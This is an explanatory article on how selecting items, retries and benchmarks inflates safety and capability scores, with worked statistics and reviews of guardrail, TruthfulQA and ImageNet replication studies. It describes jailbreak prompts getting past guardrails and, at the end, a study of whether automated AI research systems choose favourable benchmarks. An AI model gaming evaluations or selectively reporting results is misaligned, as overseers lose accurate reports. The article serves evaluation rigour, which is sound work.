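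Researchers often don't report using stepwise selection. In *How prevalent is overfitting of regression models?*, Dalicandro, Harder and colleagues (2021) examined 286 regression models from recent issues of three psychology journals. None reported automated selection, although in 21.3% the researchers had first tested candidate variables individually. Dalicandro and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have used automated selection without saying so. They write that, in hindsight, they should have flagged every model in which all the variables were significant, since Harrell treats this as a sign that someone filtered out the rest. A battery on which a model passes every item should prompt the same suspicion, though it is weaker evidence, because a very safe model could pass a fair battery of moderate size.

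### Choosing test items from random data

Psychologists had the same problem when they chose questions for tests. In *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney* (1950), the psychologist Edward Cureton made a test from 85 numbered tags. For each of 29 students, he threw the tags onto a table and recorded how each tag landed, as if it were the student's answer to a question. He then compared the results with the students' grades, kept the 24 tags that happened to match them best, and scored each student on those.

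The scores correlated with the grades at 0.82, which would be an excellent result for a real test. A rough calculation shows that choosing items this way typically produces a correlation about that high by chance. With 29 students, the best 24 of 85 random items will each correlate with the grades at about 0.3 on average, once the scorer counts each in the direction that fits the grades. Adding them together cancels much of the remaining noise, and the total correlates with the grades at a little over 0.8. If Cureton had thrown the tags again for the same students, the expected correlation would have been zero. He concluded that "baloney" was the only interpretation of a validity coefficient computed from the data used to choose the items.

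People who design questionnaires also drop items to raise *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how consistently a set of items measures the same thing. For *k* items,

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the total score varies much more than it would if the items were unrelated, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is about zero. Statistical software commonly lists what alpha would be without each item. A researcher who deletes the item whose removal raises alpha the most, recalculates and repeats is doing backward selection.

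Some of these deletions are sound. Suppose nine items all correlate with one another at 0.3 and a tenth correlates with none of them. Dropping the tenth raises alpha from 0.76 to 0.79, and the shorter questionnaire really is more consistent. But in a small sample, an item can also appear weakly related to the others by chance, and deleting it for that reason can make alpha overstate the questionnaire's consistency. Praveen Kopalle and Donald Lehmann examined this overstatement in *Alpha Inflation?* (1997).

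Selection can inflate alpha substantially even when the items have no real consistency. Suppose 50 people answer ten unrelated items. Of the 45 possible pairs of items, the most strongly correlated will have a correlation of about 0.31 by chance. A researcher who kept only that pair would report an alpha of about 0.48, when the true value is zero.

An evaluator needs results from many models to calculate alpha, and might then delete items that don't agree with the rest. This could make the battery narrower without making it better. If most items are about violence and a few are about copyright, the copyright items may look inconsistent only because models handle copyright differently. A high alpha also doesn't mean that models pass the items, since models can fail consistently too.

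### Replacing failures until 100 items pass

Cureton kept a tag in the test only if it matched the students' grades. In a safety battery, the evaluator can select items by whether the model passed them, which is also what the battery reports. Suppose a model refuses each harmful request with a probability of 80%, and an evaluator builds a battery of 100 such requests by replacing every one that the model fails to refuse.

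The evaluator replaces failures as in the earlier example of 200 requests, but now continues until none are left. The evaluator reports 100% for this model after roughly four rounds of testing. A model that refuses only half of all requests takes about eight rounds, and the evaluator reports 100% for it too.

If every candidate has the same chance *p* of passing, it takes 100/*p* candidates on average to collect 100 passes.

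| Model's true pass rate | Candidates tried, on average | Discarded, on average | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 105 | 5 | 100% |
| 80% | 125 | 25 | 100% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 100% |

The stopping rule fixes the last column at 100% before the first run, because any model that passes some of the time will eventually reach that score. The score therefore contains no information about how safe the model is. All the information is in the number of discarded items, which varies little enough to be useful. For the 80% model, the number of candidates tried has a standard deviation of about 5.6, so it will usually fall between 114 and 136. For the 50% model, it will usually fall between 172 and 228. A reader who learns that the evaluator tried 125 candidates can divide 100 by 125 to get a close estimate of the true pass rate.

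Derksen and Keselman found the same correction for regression, where the number of candidates also matters more than the number kept. The correction works only if the evaluator counts every candidate, including requests that someone tried informally and never added to the battery. It also assumes that the candidates fairly represent the target population.

The work of writing hundreds of extra requests used to discourage this, but a language model can now write them, as in Liu and colleagues' medical benchmark. Even for the 10% model in the table, the number of candidates required would be realistic.

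An evaluator may also stop before the score reaches 100%. In the running example of 200 requests with 40 failures, suppose the evaluator deletes failures one at a time until the score passes 95%. That takes 32 deletions and leaves 160 passes out of 168, or 95.2%. Each deletion raises the score by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Someone who reviews the deletions individually might find a plausible reason for each and not notice that together they removed four fifths of the failures.

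### Up to three tries

Retrying requests hides failures more thoroughly than replacing them, because the evaluator discards the failed runs and keeps the items. Suppose each request gets up to three tries and passes as soon as the model refuses once. If the model has an 80% chance of refusing on each independent run, it fails all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the request passes 99.2% of the time. A battery of 100 such requests then has a 45% chance of a perfect score without any replacements.

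Requiring the model to refuse on all three runs instead gives 0.8³, or 51.2%. This stricter rule is often closer to what matters for safety, because a user who gets a refusal can send the same request again. The model's pass rate on a single run is 80%, and readers may mistake 99.2% for that rate if the evaluator doesn't mention the retries.

The benefit of retries depends on how much the items differ. In the even pool from the previous section, where the items are fairly alike, allowing up to three tries raises the expected score from 80% to 98.2%. In the split pool, the score rises only to 91.2%, because the model almost never refuses many of the failed requests. Retries therefore help most when failures are erratic, but users still receive harmful answers when those failures occur.

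Combining retries with replacement makes the number of discarded items nearly useless for judging a model's safety. If every request has the same 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs only about 101 candidates to fill a battery of 100, and discards about one item instead of the 25 expected without retries. If the chance is 50%, the evaluator needs about 114 candidates and discards about 14 instead of 100. Both models look far safer than they are, even to a reader who asks how many items the evaluator discarded.

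The total number of runs still distinguishes the two models. Collecting 100 passes takes 125 runs on average with the 80% model and 200 with the 50% model, however the evaluator divides those runs between retries and new items. When items differ in difficulty, dividing passes by total runs underestimates the pass rate, because only the harder items get second and third tries. In the split pool, the evaluator would need about 145 runs, giving an estimated pass rate of 69% instead of 80%. The evaluator can avoid both errors by averaging the first-run results for all candidates, including discarded items, which gives a figure close to the true rate.

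### Why a second sample gives a different battery

A stepwise search can fail to replicate even when two people follow the same rule. Mundry and Nunn note that in regression, slight changes in the data can alter which variables end up in the final equation and the order in which they enter. Test batteries are unstable in the same way. Suppose every request has an 80% chance of passing, and two evaluators separately run the same 125 requests and discard the failures. Each discards about 25 requests, but their discards have only about five requests in common. If one evaluator dropped a request as "ambiguous" because the model failed it, the other will usually have kept it.

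If the model instead always passes some requests and always fails others, the two evaluators will discard the same ones. Their batteries will be identical but just as unrepresentative, so agreement between two selected batteries is not evidence that either is fair.

The differences grow when early results determine which items the evaluator considers later. This is called *path dependence*, and the near tie in the cement data is a small example. It can determine which subject a safety battery mostly tests. Suppose an evaluator tries ten requests about fraud and ten about weapons, and the model has an 80% chance of refusing each one. By chance, one category will have more refusals than the other about 78% of the time. If the evaluator concludes that the requests in the other category are badly written and takes the remaining 80 from the category with more refusals, the final battery will have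 90 requests on one subject and ten on the other. A second evaluator who starts with 20 new requests is equally likely to end up with the same emphasis or the opposite one.

Here the choice affects only the battery's content, because the model is equally safe in both categories. Suppose instead that the model refuses 90% of the fraud requests and 70% of the weapons requests, and that both are equally common in the target population. The fraud requests will have the higher pass rate in the first 20 about 81% of the time. When they do, the evaluator will build a battery that is 90% fraud requests, with an expected pass rate of about 88% instead of 80%, without deleting, replacing or retrying any items.

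## Does searching all subsets do better than stepwise selection?

A stepwise search can produce different batteries depending on which change comes first. An evaluator can avoid this with *all-subsets selection*, which means scoring every subset of the candidate pool and keeping the one that does best on a stated criterion. Statisticians also call this best subset selection or exhaustive search.

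Suppose a developer has run ten benchmarks and wants to report four. An all-subsets search scores all 210 possible sets of four. Forward selection scores only 34 sets: the ten single benchmarks, nine pairs that contain the first choice, eight sets of three and seven of the 210 sets of four. To choose eight benchmarks from 100, forward selection would score 772 sets and an all-subsets search about 186 billion.

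### When both searches pick the same benchmarks

Searching all subsets does no better than stepwise selection if the criterion is the plain average of existing scores. Forward selection takes the benchmark with the highest score, then the second highest, and after four steps it has the top four. No other set of four can have a higher average. Backward selection, which drops the lowest-scoring benchmark each time, ends with the same four.

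The inflation is therefore the same too. With either search, the best four of the ten benchmarks in the earlier example averaged 3.6 points too high when the true rates were equal and 9.6 points too high when they varied.

The number of subsets is also a poor guide to the size of the bias. When the true rates are equal, the average of four scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the 210 averages were independent, the highest would lie about 5.5 points above the true rate. It actually lies 3.6 points above, because the averages all come from the same ten scores and most pairs share benchmarks.

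Single items work the same way: no search can beat simply keeping the ones that passed.

This assumes that the scores stay fixed. If the developer re-runs a benchmark whenever the score is disappointing, stepwise selection can reach a higher average than any search of the original scores, because it also selects among runs.

### When they pick different ones

Searching all subsets and stepwise selection can produce different batteries when the value of a benchmark depends on which others are in the battery. Suppose the developer wants to claim that its model is safer than two rivals, A and B. On each benchmark, the model's *margin* over a rival is its pass rate minus the rival's, in percentage points. For each rival, the developer averages the margins across the battery, then uses the smaller of the two averages as the selection criterion. If it is positive, the model beats both rivals on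 average.

| Battery | Average margin over A | Average margin over B | Criterion (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Y | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| Z | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| X and Z | +1.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Y and Z | −0.9 | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| X and Y | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| X, Y and Z | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Forward selection starts with Z, the only benchmark on which the model beats both rivals. It must then add X or Y, and either choice lowers the criterion to −0.9. An all-subsets search of the three pairs selects X and Y, for which the criterion is +0.5. Each scores poorly alone, but the model's strength on one makes up for its weakness on the other.

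Other stepwise rules would have found this pair. Backward selection starts with all three benchmarks and drops Z. If a developer had reached X and Z and could swap one benchmark, they would replace Z with Y. But with more candidates, these rules can also stop at a local optimum, a set that no single permitted change improves even though a better set exists. *What is in the model?* (Xu, Ferreira and Tegge, 2025) describes this general problem.

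Regression has the same difficulty when explanatory variables overlap. If the variables are uncorrelated, each one adds a fixed amount to R², and the two searches choose the same variables at any given size. In the cement data from the previous section, *x*₂ and *x*₄ overlap. Forward selection takes *x*₄ and then *x*₁, which together have an R² of 97.2%. An all-subsets search finds *x*₁ and *x*₂, which reach 97.9%.

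### A higher score, but how much of it is real?

When both searches use the same results, criterion and battery size, all-subsets selection never chooses a lower-scoring battery than forward selection does, because the 210 batteries it compares include the one forward selection chooses.

Whether the extra score is real depends on the true margins. Suppose the model is exactly level with both rivals on all three benchmarks, and the margins in the table are due to chance. Every possible battery then has a true value of zero, so the all-subsets score of +0.5 is half a point too high and the forward-selection score of −0.9 is too low. With other random results, both scores might be positive, but any extra score from the wider search would still be extra inflation. The wider search therefore inflates the score more on average, provided the two searches sometimes give different scores.

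Suppose the margins in the table are the true ones. Then X and Y are the best pair by this criterion, and the result would hold on fresh items from those two benchmarks. The wider search has found a truly better pair that forward selection missed. But "best" here still means most favourable to the developer. A reader who wants to know how the model compares in general needs the criterion's value across all three benchmarks, which is +0.4.

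In *Selection of Subsets of Regression Variables* (1984), the statistician Alan Miller called the chance part of this effect *competition bias*, because variables compete for places in the equation and those favoured by chance tend to be chosen. He distinguished it from the bias due to leaving out variables that matter and the bias due to the rule for when to stop. He warned that competition bias can reach two standard errors or more when researchers estimate the effects from the same data they used to choose the variables.

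The bias grows with the number of scores compared. If the ten benchmarks have equal true rates, the highest score is about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. With 30 benchmarks, it would be about two standard errors too high.

The problem also occurs outside regression. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) examines it in machine learning and concludes that it applies to any method that optimises a selection criterion over a finite sample of data.

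### Comparisons on new data

A wider search is worthwhile only if its advantage holds on data not used for the selection. Most of the evidence comes from regression and classification, where researchers choose variables. None of the studies below involved choosing items for a safety battery.

Murtaugh (2009), in *Performance of several variable-selection methods applied to real ecological data*, used 12 data sets on subjects such as fish species in lakes and bacteria in rivers. Each had five to ten candidate variables. He randomly split each data set 2,000 times. For each split, he used about three quarters of the observations to choose and fit an equation, then measured its prediction errors on the rest.

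The stepwise and all-subsets searches kept about the same number of variables and predicted about equally well. Murtaugh ran both searches with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and again with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which usually penalises extra variables more heavily. His table of standardised errors allows 24 direct comparisons. Stepwise selection did better in ten, all-subsets selection did better in six, and the two tied to two decimal places in eight. Most of the differences are tiny.

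The smallest data set, on oxygen demand in the Deschutes River, had 26 observations and eight candidate variables. With the BIC, the all-subsets search kept an average of 3.2 variables and the stepwise search 2.2. The all-subsets equations predicted slightly worse. Another of Murtaugh's methods chose no variables for these data and predicted the average every time, and it predicted better than both searches.

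Murtaugh presents his results as a challenge to critics of stepwise selection, including Mundry and Nunn, but he measured something different. Mundry and Nunn looked at how often stepwise selection makes noise look significant. Murtaugh found that the selected equations can still predict usefully, and that a wider search doesn't make them predict better, but he accepts that their p-values are difficult or impossible to interpret. He also cautions that he gathered the data sets opportunistically, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

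Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, similarly found that best subset and forward stepwise selection predicted about equally well in simulations with between ten and 1,000 candidate variables. This held as they varied how strongly the variables were correlated, how many of them mattered, and how much of the response was noise. For each method, they used separate validation data to decide how many variables to keep.

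This contradicted a 2016 paper by Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, in which forward selection did quite poorly. Hastie and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the rule each study used to stop forward selection. The 2016 paper used AIC for forward selection but validation data for the other methods. Forward selection's disadvantage disappeared once it could use validation data too, so the stopping rule mattered more than the breadth of the search.

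The search of all subsets may have been at some disadvantage, because Hastie and colleagues gave their software at most three minutes for each subset size. With 100 candidates, the software proved it had found the best subset for only about 18 of the 50 sizes on average, and with 1,000 candidates, for fewer than two. It may have found the best subset for other sizes without proving it. Even with the time limit, running the search for all 50 sizes with 100 candidates took about two hours, while forward selection took less than a second.

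Both searches also fitted noise. Hastie and colleagues measured this with *effective degrees of freedom*, a measure of how closely an equation's predictions follow random variation in the data used to fit it. An equation with five variables chosen in advance has five, but in a simulation with 30 candidate variables, the equations from both searches had more effective degrees of freedom than variables. When the data were very noisy, both searches usually predicted worse than the lasso, a method that shrinks its estimates toward zero.

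A later comparison, *Variable selection in linear regression models* (2023), also found that forward and best subset selection performed nearly identically, and it questions the usual assumption that best subset selection is best in principle.

### Finding the right variables

Two equations can predict equally well even if one contains the wrong variables, so similar predictions don't mean that the searches are equally good at finding the right ones. Xu and colleagues tested how well the searches find the right variables. In one of their simulations, three of six candidate variables affected the response. Six candidates give only 64 possible equations, so an exhaustive search is easy.

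With BIC, the exhaustive search picked exactly the right three variables almost every time once the sample was large enough. When the variables were uncorrelated, this took 100 to 200 observations for large effects and 1,600 to 3,200 for small ones. Stepwise selection levelled off at about 90% of the time, but an exhaustive search with AIC levelled off at about 69%. However large the sample, a useless variable has about a 16% chance of improving AIC, and searching more subsets doesn't reduce that chance.

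The stepwise result is harder to explain. In large samples, the three real variables should stand out enough for a stepwise search to find them, and the BIC should keep the useless ones out. Part of the gap between 90% and 100% is probably due to how the stepwise procedure added or removed variables. The study is still reasonable evidence that an exhaustive search can find the right subset when the pool is small, the criterion is suitable and there are plenty of data.

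An evaluator might similarly want the four benchmarks that best reproduce the average across all ten, if running all ten every week is too expensive. An all-subsets search could find a better set than forward selection, because benchmarks that err in opposite directions can balance each other. Results from many models would make the choice more reliable, for the same reason that larger samples helped in the simulation.

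### When a heavier search only appears to win

The gains reported for wider searches have sometimes come partly from how researchers measured them. Reunanen (2003), in *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods*, examined studies that guided each search with *cross-validation*, which repeatedly fits a model to most of the data and tests it on the rest. The score is a fair estimate for a single subset chosen in advance, but a search that compares thousands of subsets will tend to find some whose scores are high by chance, and a more exhaustive search is more likely to find them. When Reunanen compared the methods on independent test data instead, some of the published claims that more exhaustive searches were superior did not hold up.

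*Less Biased Measurement of Feature Selection Benefits*, a later book chapter by Reunanen, shows how far the apparent benefit of a search can exceed the real one. In one example, the task is to sort radar readings of the ionosphere into two classes, with 34 candidate variables and 176 observations for the search. Forward selection appeared to improve accuracy by 14 percentage points over using all 34 variables, but the improvement was 2 points on data that the search had never used. Even a fairly narrow search can therefore produce a gain that mostly disappears on new data, though this example doesn't compare forward selection with a wider search.

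Reunanen took a common precaution and repeated the whole search inside a second round of cross-validation, but this removed only part of the bias. It gave a fair score for each subset size, and he then introduced a new selection effect by choosing the size with the highest score. The apparent improvement was 5 points, when the real one was still about 2.

A developer who compares batteries of three, four and five benchmarks and reports the most favourable does the same thing. An evaluator cannot use the scores that guided the two searches to show that an all-subsets search produced a better battery than a stepwise one, because the all-subsets score will be at least as high even when the batteries are equally good.

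### Making the search public

Another advantage of all-subsets selection is that outsiders can repeat it. Anyone with the same ten scores and the same criterion will get the same four benchmarks, apart from ties. Stepwise selection is just as repeatable if a computer follows a written rule. It usually isn't when done by hand, because the person drops a benchmark, looks at the result and then decides what to do next, and nobody knows what they would have done if the scores had been different.

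An outsider can also correct for a search of known size. Suppose the developer wants to show that the model's true pass rate is above 80%. The average of four benchmarks chosen in advance has a standard error of 2 points, so a conventional test at the 5% level requires an average of at least 83.3%. If every benchmark's true rate is 80%, the best four of ten still average 83.6%, so a developer who picks those four and uses the conventional test will wrongly pass more than half the time.

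One correction is to divide the 5% by the 210 possible batteries, which raises the required average to about 87%. This is stricter than necessary because the batteries overlap so much. A more accurate method is to simulate ten equally hard benchmarks many times, choose the best four each time, and find the average that only 5% of these selections exceed. In this example, that average is about 86%.

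Either correction depends on an honest count of the possible sets. If the developer ran 12 benchmarks but mentioned only ten, there were 495 possible sets of four. If it considered sets of three, four and five from the ten, there were 582. Trying several criteria or changing the scoring rule adds further chances to find a favourable result. If someone has already trimmed the pool after looking at the results, an exhaustive search of it will appear more rigorous than it is.

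The developer could also publish the results for every subset instead of only the best. Suppose the ten scores are 96, 92, 88, 85, 82, 79, 76, 72, 68 and 62. The best four average 90.25% and the worst four 69.5%. The average over all 210 possible sets of four is 80%, the same as the average of the ten scores, because every benchmark appears in the same number of sets. Only six sets reach 88%. A reader who sees "90% across four benchmarks" alongside this distribution can tell that the developer chose the highest-scoring set.

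For a plain average, publishing the ten scores would be just as useful, since readers can calculate the distribution from them. The distribution adds more when the developer makes a claim about rankings or margins, which are hard to judge from a list of scores. It shows how much the result depends on which benchmarks the developer chose from this pool, but it isn't a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty about how the model would perform on new benchmarks. If the developer reported nine of the ten, the subsets of nine would all give similar averages, even if the pool was unrepresentative.

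### An audit of forecasting methods

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) carried out an audit of this kind on methods that predict future values from past ones, such as next month's number of tourists. They asked how many methods a researcher could present as the best by choosing which datasets to report. Papers that introduce new forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets, which leaves plenty of room for choice.

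They compared 13 methods, seven of them classical statistical techniques and six based on neural networks. They say they used 13 datasets, although their table lists 14. They measured each method's forecast error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value. They then ranked the methods on subsets of the datasets and looked for the subsets where each method ranked highest.

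By choosing the right four datasets, a researcher could make six of the 13 methods (46%) rank first and 10 (77%) rank in the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to seven (54%) and 12 (92%). Even with six datasets, 10 methods (77%) could reach the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

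Two of the neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Yet Informer came first overall on one set of five datasets, and TCN came first overall on a set of six. Exponential smoothing, a classical method, was more consistent and tied for the best median rank, although it came 12th on one dataset. A paper that reported only the six datasets that favored TCN would not show how badly TCN did on others.

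These percentages describe what a researcher *could* report, not how often researchers choose datasets by their results. A method counts as a possible winner if it ranks first on even one subset. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a method that wins on one of them adds as much to the 46% as a method that wins on 500. The share of subsets that each method wins would be more informative.

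The figures come from forecasting accuracy, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for safety. If models rank in much the same order on every safety benchmark, choosing among the benchmarks will rarely change which model comes first. But if one model refuses more requests about weapons and another refuses more about fraud, the choice of benchmarks could change which looks safer.

Once several models have scores on the same ten benchmarks, a safety evaluator could check how much a developer's claim to have the safest model depends on which four benchmarks it reported. A computer can rank the models on all 210 sets of four in well under a second, without any new tests. If the developer's model comes first on 190 sets, the claim hardly depends on the choice of benchmarks. If the model comes first on only three, including the one reported, the claim depends almost entirely on that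 choice.

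## How large is the effect in published AI evaluations?

Models often score much lower on a new test than on an established one, and researchers have measured several of these large drops. Contamination, training on the test or harder new items can also cause them, so a large drop is not in itself evidence of item selection.

### Guardrails tested on public and new prompts

A guardrail is a model that screens requests before they reach a chatbot and labels each one harmful or safe. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, including JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful and harmless requests, and two collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Young wrote the other 145 for the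 study. A guardrail passed an item if it labeled the prompt correctly.

Young gives both scores for nine of the guardrails, and all nine did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on the public prompts, 91.0%, and fell to 33.8% on the new ones, a 57-point drop that chance cannot explain. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. That drop could be due to chance, because with only 145 new prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference is between 8 and 9 points.

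Part of the drop for some guardrails comes from the mix of prompts. The public set has 500 harmless prompts and the new set has only ten, so a guardrail that labels nearly everything safe will score much better on the public set. Young also gives each guardrail's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, which is enough to calculate its accuracy on the harmful prompts in each set, within a range that depends on how many of the ten harmless new prompts it labelled correctly.

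| Guardrail | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful prompts only: public | Harmful prompts only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to lose 26 points, but it catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard-8B loses at least 53 points even when only harmful prompts are counted.

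The new prompts are also harder. One of Young's examples of a public prompt asks for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one new prompt, a supposed vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. The second request contains far fewer signs of harm for a guardrail to detect, and some people might not call it harmful. Young wrote many of the new prompts to hide a harmful purpose behind a business or research setting, and acknowledges that this may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to succeed. Across all the guardrails, 96.8% of the labels for the business prompts were wrong.

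These prompts were new to the guardrails, but they are not fresh items in the sense used here, because they come from a different population than the public ones. Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts, and also lists a change in the type of prompt as a possible explanation. The 57 points show how badly a high score can carry over to a different kind of attack. They do not estimate inflation from item selection, because nobody chose the public prompts based on whether Qwen3Guard-8B labelled them correctly.

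### How much room there is to choose among safety benchmarks

Young's results are more informative about selection among whole benchmarks. Across all the guardrails, the error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% on the JailbreakBench categories, but 56.9% on one collection of jailbreaks and 54.8% on the other. Reporting only JailbreakBench would cut the reported error rate on harmful prompts by about half or more. Like the audit of forecasting datasets in the previous section, this shows the possible effect of selective reporting, not what developers actually do.

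The choice of benchmark also matters for the opposite failure, refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two benchmarks: XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which uses ambiguous and borderline requests. It concludes that a model can look well calibrated on one benchmark and refuse far too much on another. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused only 4.22% of the safe prompts.

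*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares how models rank on established safety tests with how they rank on newly generated prompts. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation for the Simple Safety test was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on how the new prompts were generated. For LlamaGuard-1, it was −0.06 in both cases. If the measure is Kendall's tau, as the notation suggests, Simple Safety puts about four in five pairs of models in the same order as the new prompts, while LlamaGuard-1 does so for about half, as expected by chance. A developer who wanted to rank first could therefore benefit from choosing which test to report. Scores can still be inflated when the correlation is high, because a test that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

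### A rebuilt holdout set for TruthfulQA

An earlier study, *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024), controlled for difficulty much more carefully. It looked at TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA's questions are public, so models may have trained on them. The researchers wrote a new set of questions to match one part of the test, without help from language models, and compared the scores of 20 models on the two sets.

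The researchers used four tests to check that the new questions were equivalent to the original TruthfulQA questions. Three models that predate TruthfulQA, and so could not have trained on it, should do equally well on both sets. People shown two old questions and one new one should not be able to pick out the new one more than a third of the time. A language model trained to tell the sets apart should do no better than chance, and a numerical measure of the questions' meaning should not separate them. The new set passed all four tests. For example, people identified the new question 31.3% of the time.

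The models' scores were up to 16 percentage points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. The 16-point drop is the largest of 20 noisy estimates, so that model's true drop is probably somewhat smaller (the winner's curse).

The check on difficulty was not very precise. The older models' scores on the two sets differed by only 1.2 to 3.3 points, but the margin of error was 7 or 8 points for two of the three models. Haimes and colleagues also expected such a set to need several rounds of revision, and passing after repeated revisions is weaker evidence than passing on the first attempt. Even so, a small difference in difficulty is unlikely to account for drops of 11 to 16 points.

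The study measures the effect of making a test public, which includes contamination, training on similar questions and choosing between versions of a model by their TruthfulQA scores. It does not measure the effect of item selection, because nobody had picked the questions in this part of TruthfulQA for being ones that these 20 models passed. The drops also don't show how much contamination contributed. In an earlier study, Mistral 7B reproduced hidden answer options from TruthfulQA more often than GPT-4 or ChatGPT did, yet its drop was the smallest of the three.

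The other part of TruthfulQA does involve item selection, but in the opposite direction. Its creators tested questions on a version of GPT-3 and discarded the ones it answered correctly. Haimes and colleagues found that two related models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions, as one would expect. They could not build an equivalent new set for the filtered part because that version of GPT-3 was no longer available. The same could happen with a battery of passed items if the developer retires the model used to choose them.

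*HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark of false statements by models, notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated. These errors also affect any comparison of this kind, because a model that has memorised an outdated answer will pass an item that a better-informed model fails.

Similar studies of capability tests often have weaker evidence that the two sets of questions match. When other researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to compare with a popular public set, models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems. Haimes and colleagues applied their tests to those problems and found detectable differences between the two sets, which may explain part of the drop.

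### Noise in the choice of images for ImageNet

The clearest evidence on noisy item selection comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to test image classifiers. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second version, ImageNet-v2, to find out whether classifiers would do as well on new photographs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

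Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones. They showed paid annotators candidate photographs from Flickr, along with some of the original ImageNet photographs, and asked them to select the ones that matched a given label. About ten annotators saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. For each label, the researchers then chose ten Flickr photographs whose selection frequencies matched the distribution in ImageNet.

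In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in this step. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select a photograph. Most Flickr candidates were of lower quality than the ImageNet photographs, so a candidate that scored 75% had probably scored above its true rate, while an ImageNet photograph with the same score was more likely to have scored below its true rate. Because of this regression to the mean, matching by score paired ImageNet photographs with slightly worse Flickr ones.

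They illustrate the effect with the Beta distribution. Suppose the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow Beta(*a*, *b*), those of ImageNet follow Beta(*a* + 1, *b*), and *n* annotators rate each photograph. The photographs chosen to match ImageNet then behave like a mixture of the two groups, and the share that behaves like ImageNet is

*n* / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

With *a* = *b* = 2 and ten annotators, this share is 10/14, or 71%, and the other 29% behave like unfiltered Flickr photographs. With 40 annotators, the share rises to 91%. With one annotator, the formula gives *r*, the correlation between two runs in the earlier calculations, so selecting a safety item based on one model run is as noisy as selecting a photograph based on one annotator's opinion.

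To measure the effect in the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators rate each photograph. ImageNet-v2's average selection frequency was slightly higher than ImageNet's in the original ratings (73% against 71%) but lower in the new ones (80.7% against 85.2%). Both averages rose, partly because the new study screened its annotators, but only the gap between them matters here.

They then estimated how accurate classifiers would have been if the two sets had really matched. The original drop in accuracy averaged 11.7 points, and reweighting the photographs by the new ratings reduced it to 5.7 points. Ratings from forty annotators are still noisy, and two methods of correcting for that noise reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues prefer the 3.6-point estimate, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points. On that estimate, noise in the selection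 measure accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70% of the drop.

They also found the effect in Recht and colleagues' data. When they matched photographs using only five annotators' ratings, those ratings overestimated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the remaining annotators' ratings. Using five annotators instead of ten to choose the photographs also widened the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points.

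This study isolates selection better than the others, but it selected images by human ratings rather than by the classifiers' results. Its selection also made the new set too hard, whereas keeping items a model passed makes the old set too easy. An evaluator who uses a few runs to match new safety prompts to the difficulty of an existing battery could make the same mistake and overestimate the inflation. The remaining 3.6 points may reflect years of tuning to ImageNet or harmless differences between the photographs, and the study cannot separate these. In most replications of this kind, progress on the old test carries over to the new one, even though the scores are lower.

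### Do automated research systems choose favourable tests?

Some software now uses language models to carry out research projects from the first idea to the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose favourable benchmarks or use test results to select what to report. To rule out contamination, they invented a task in which a program must classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

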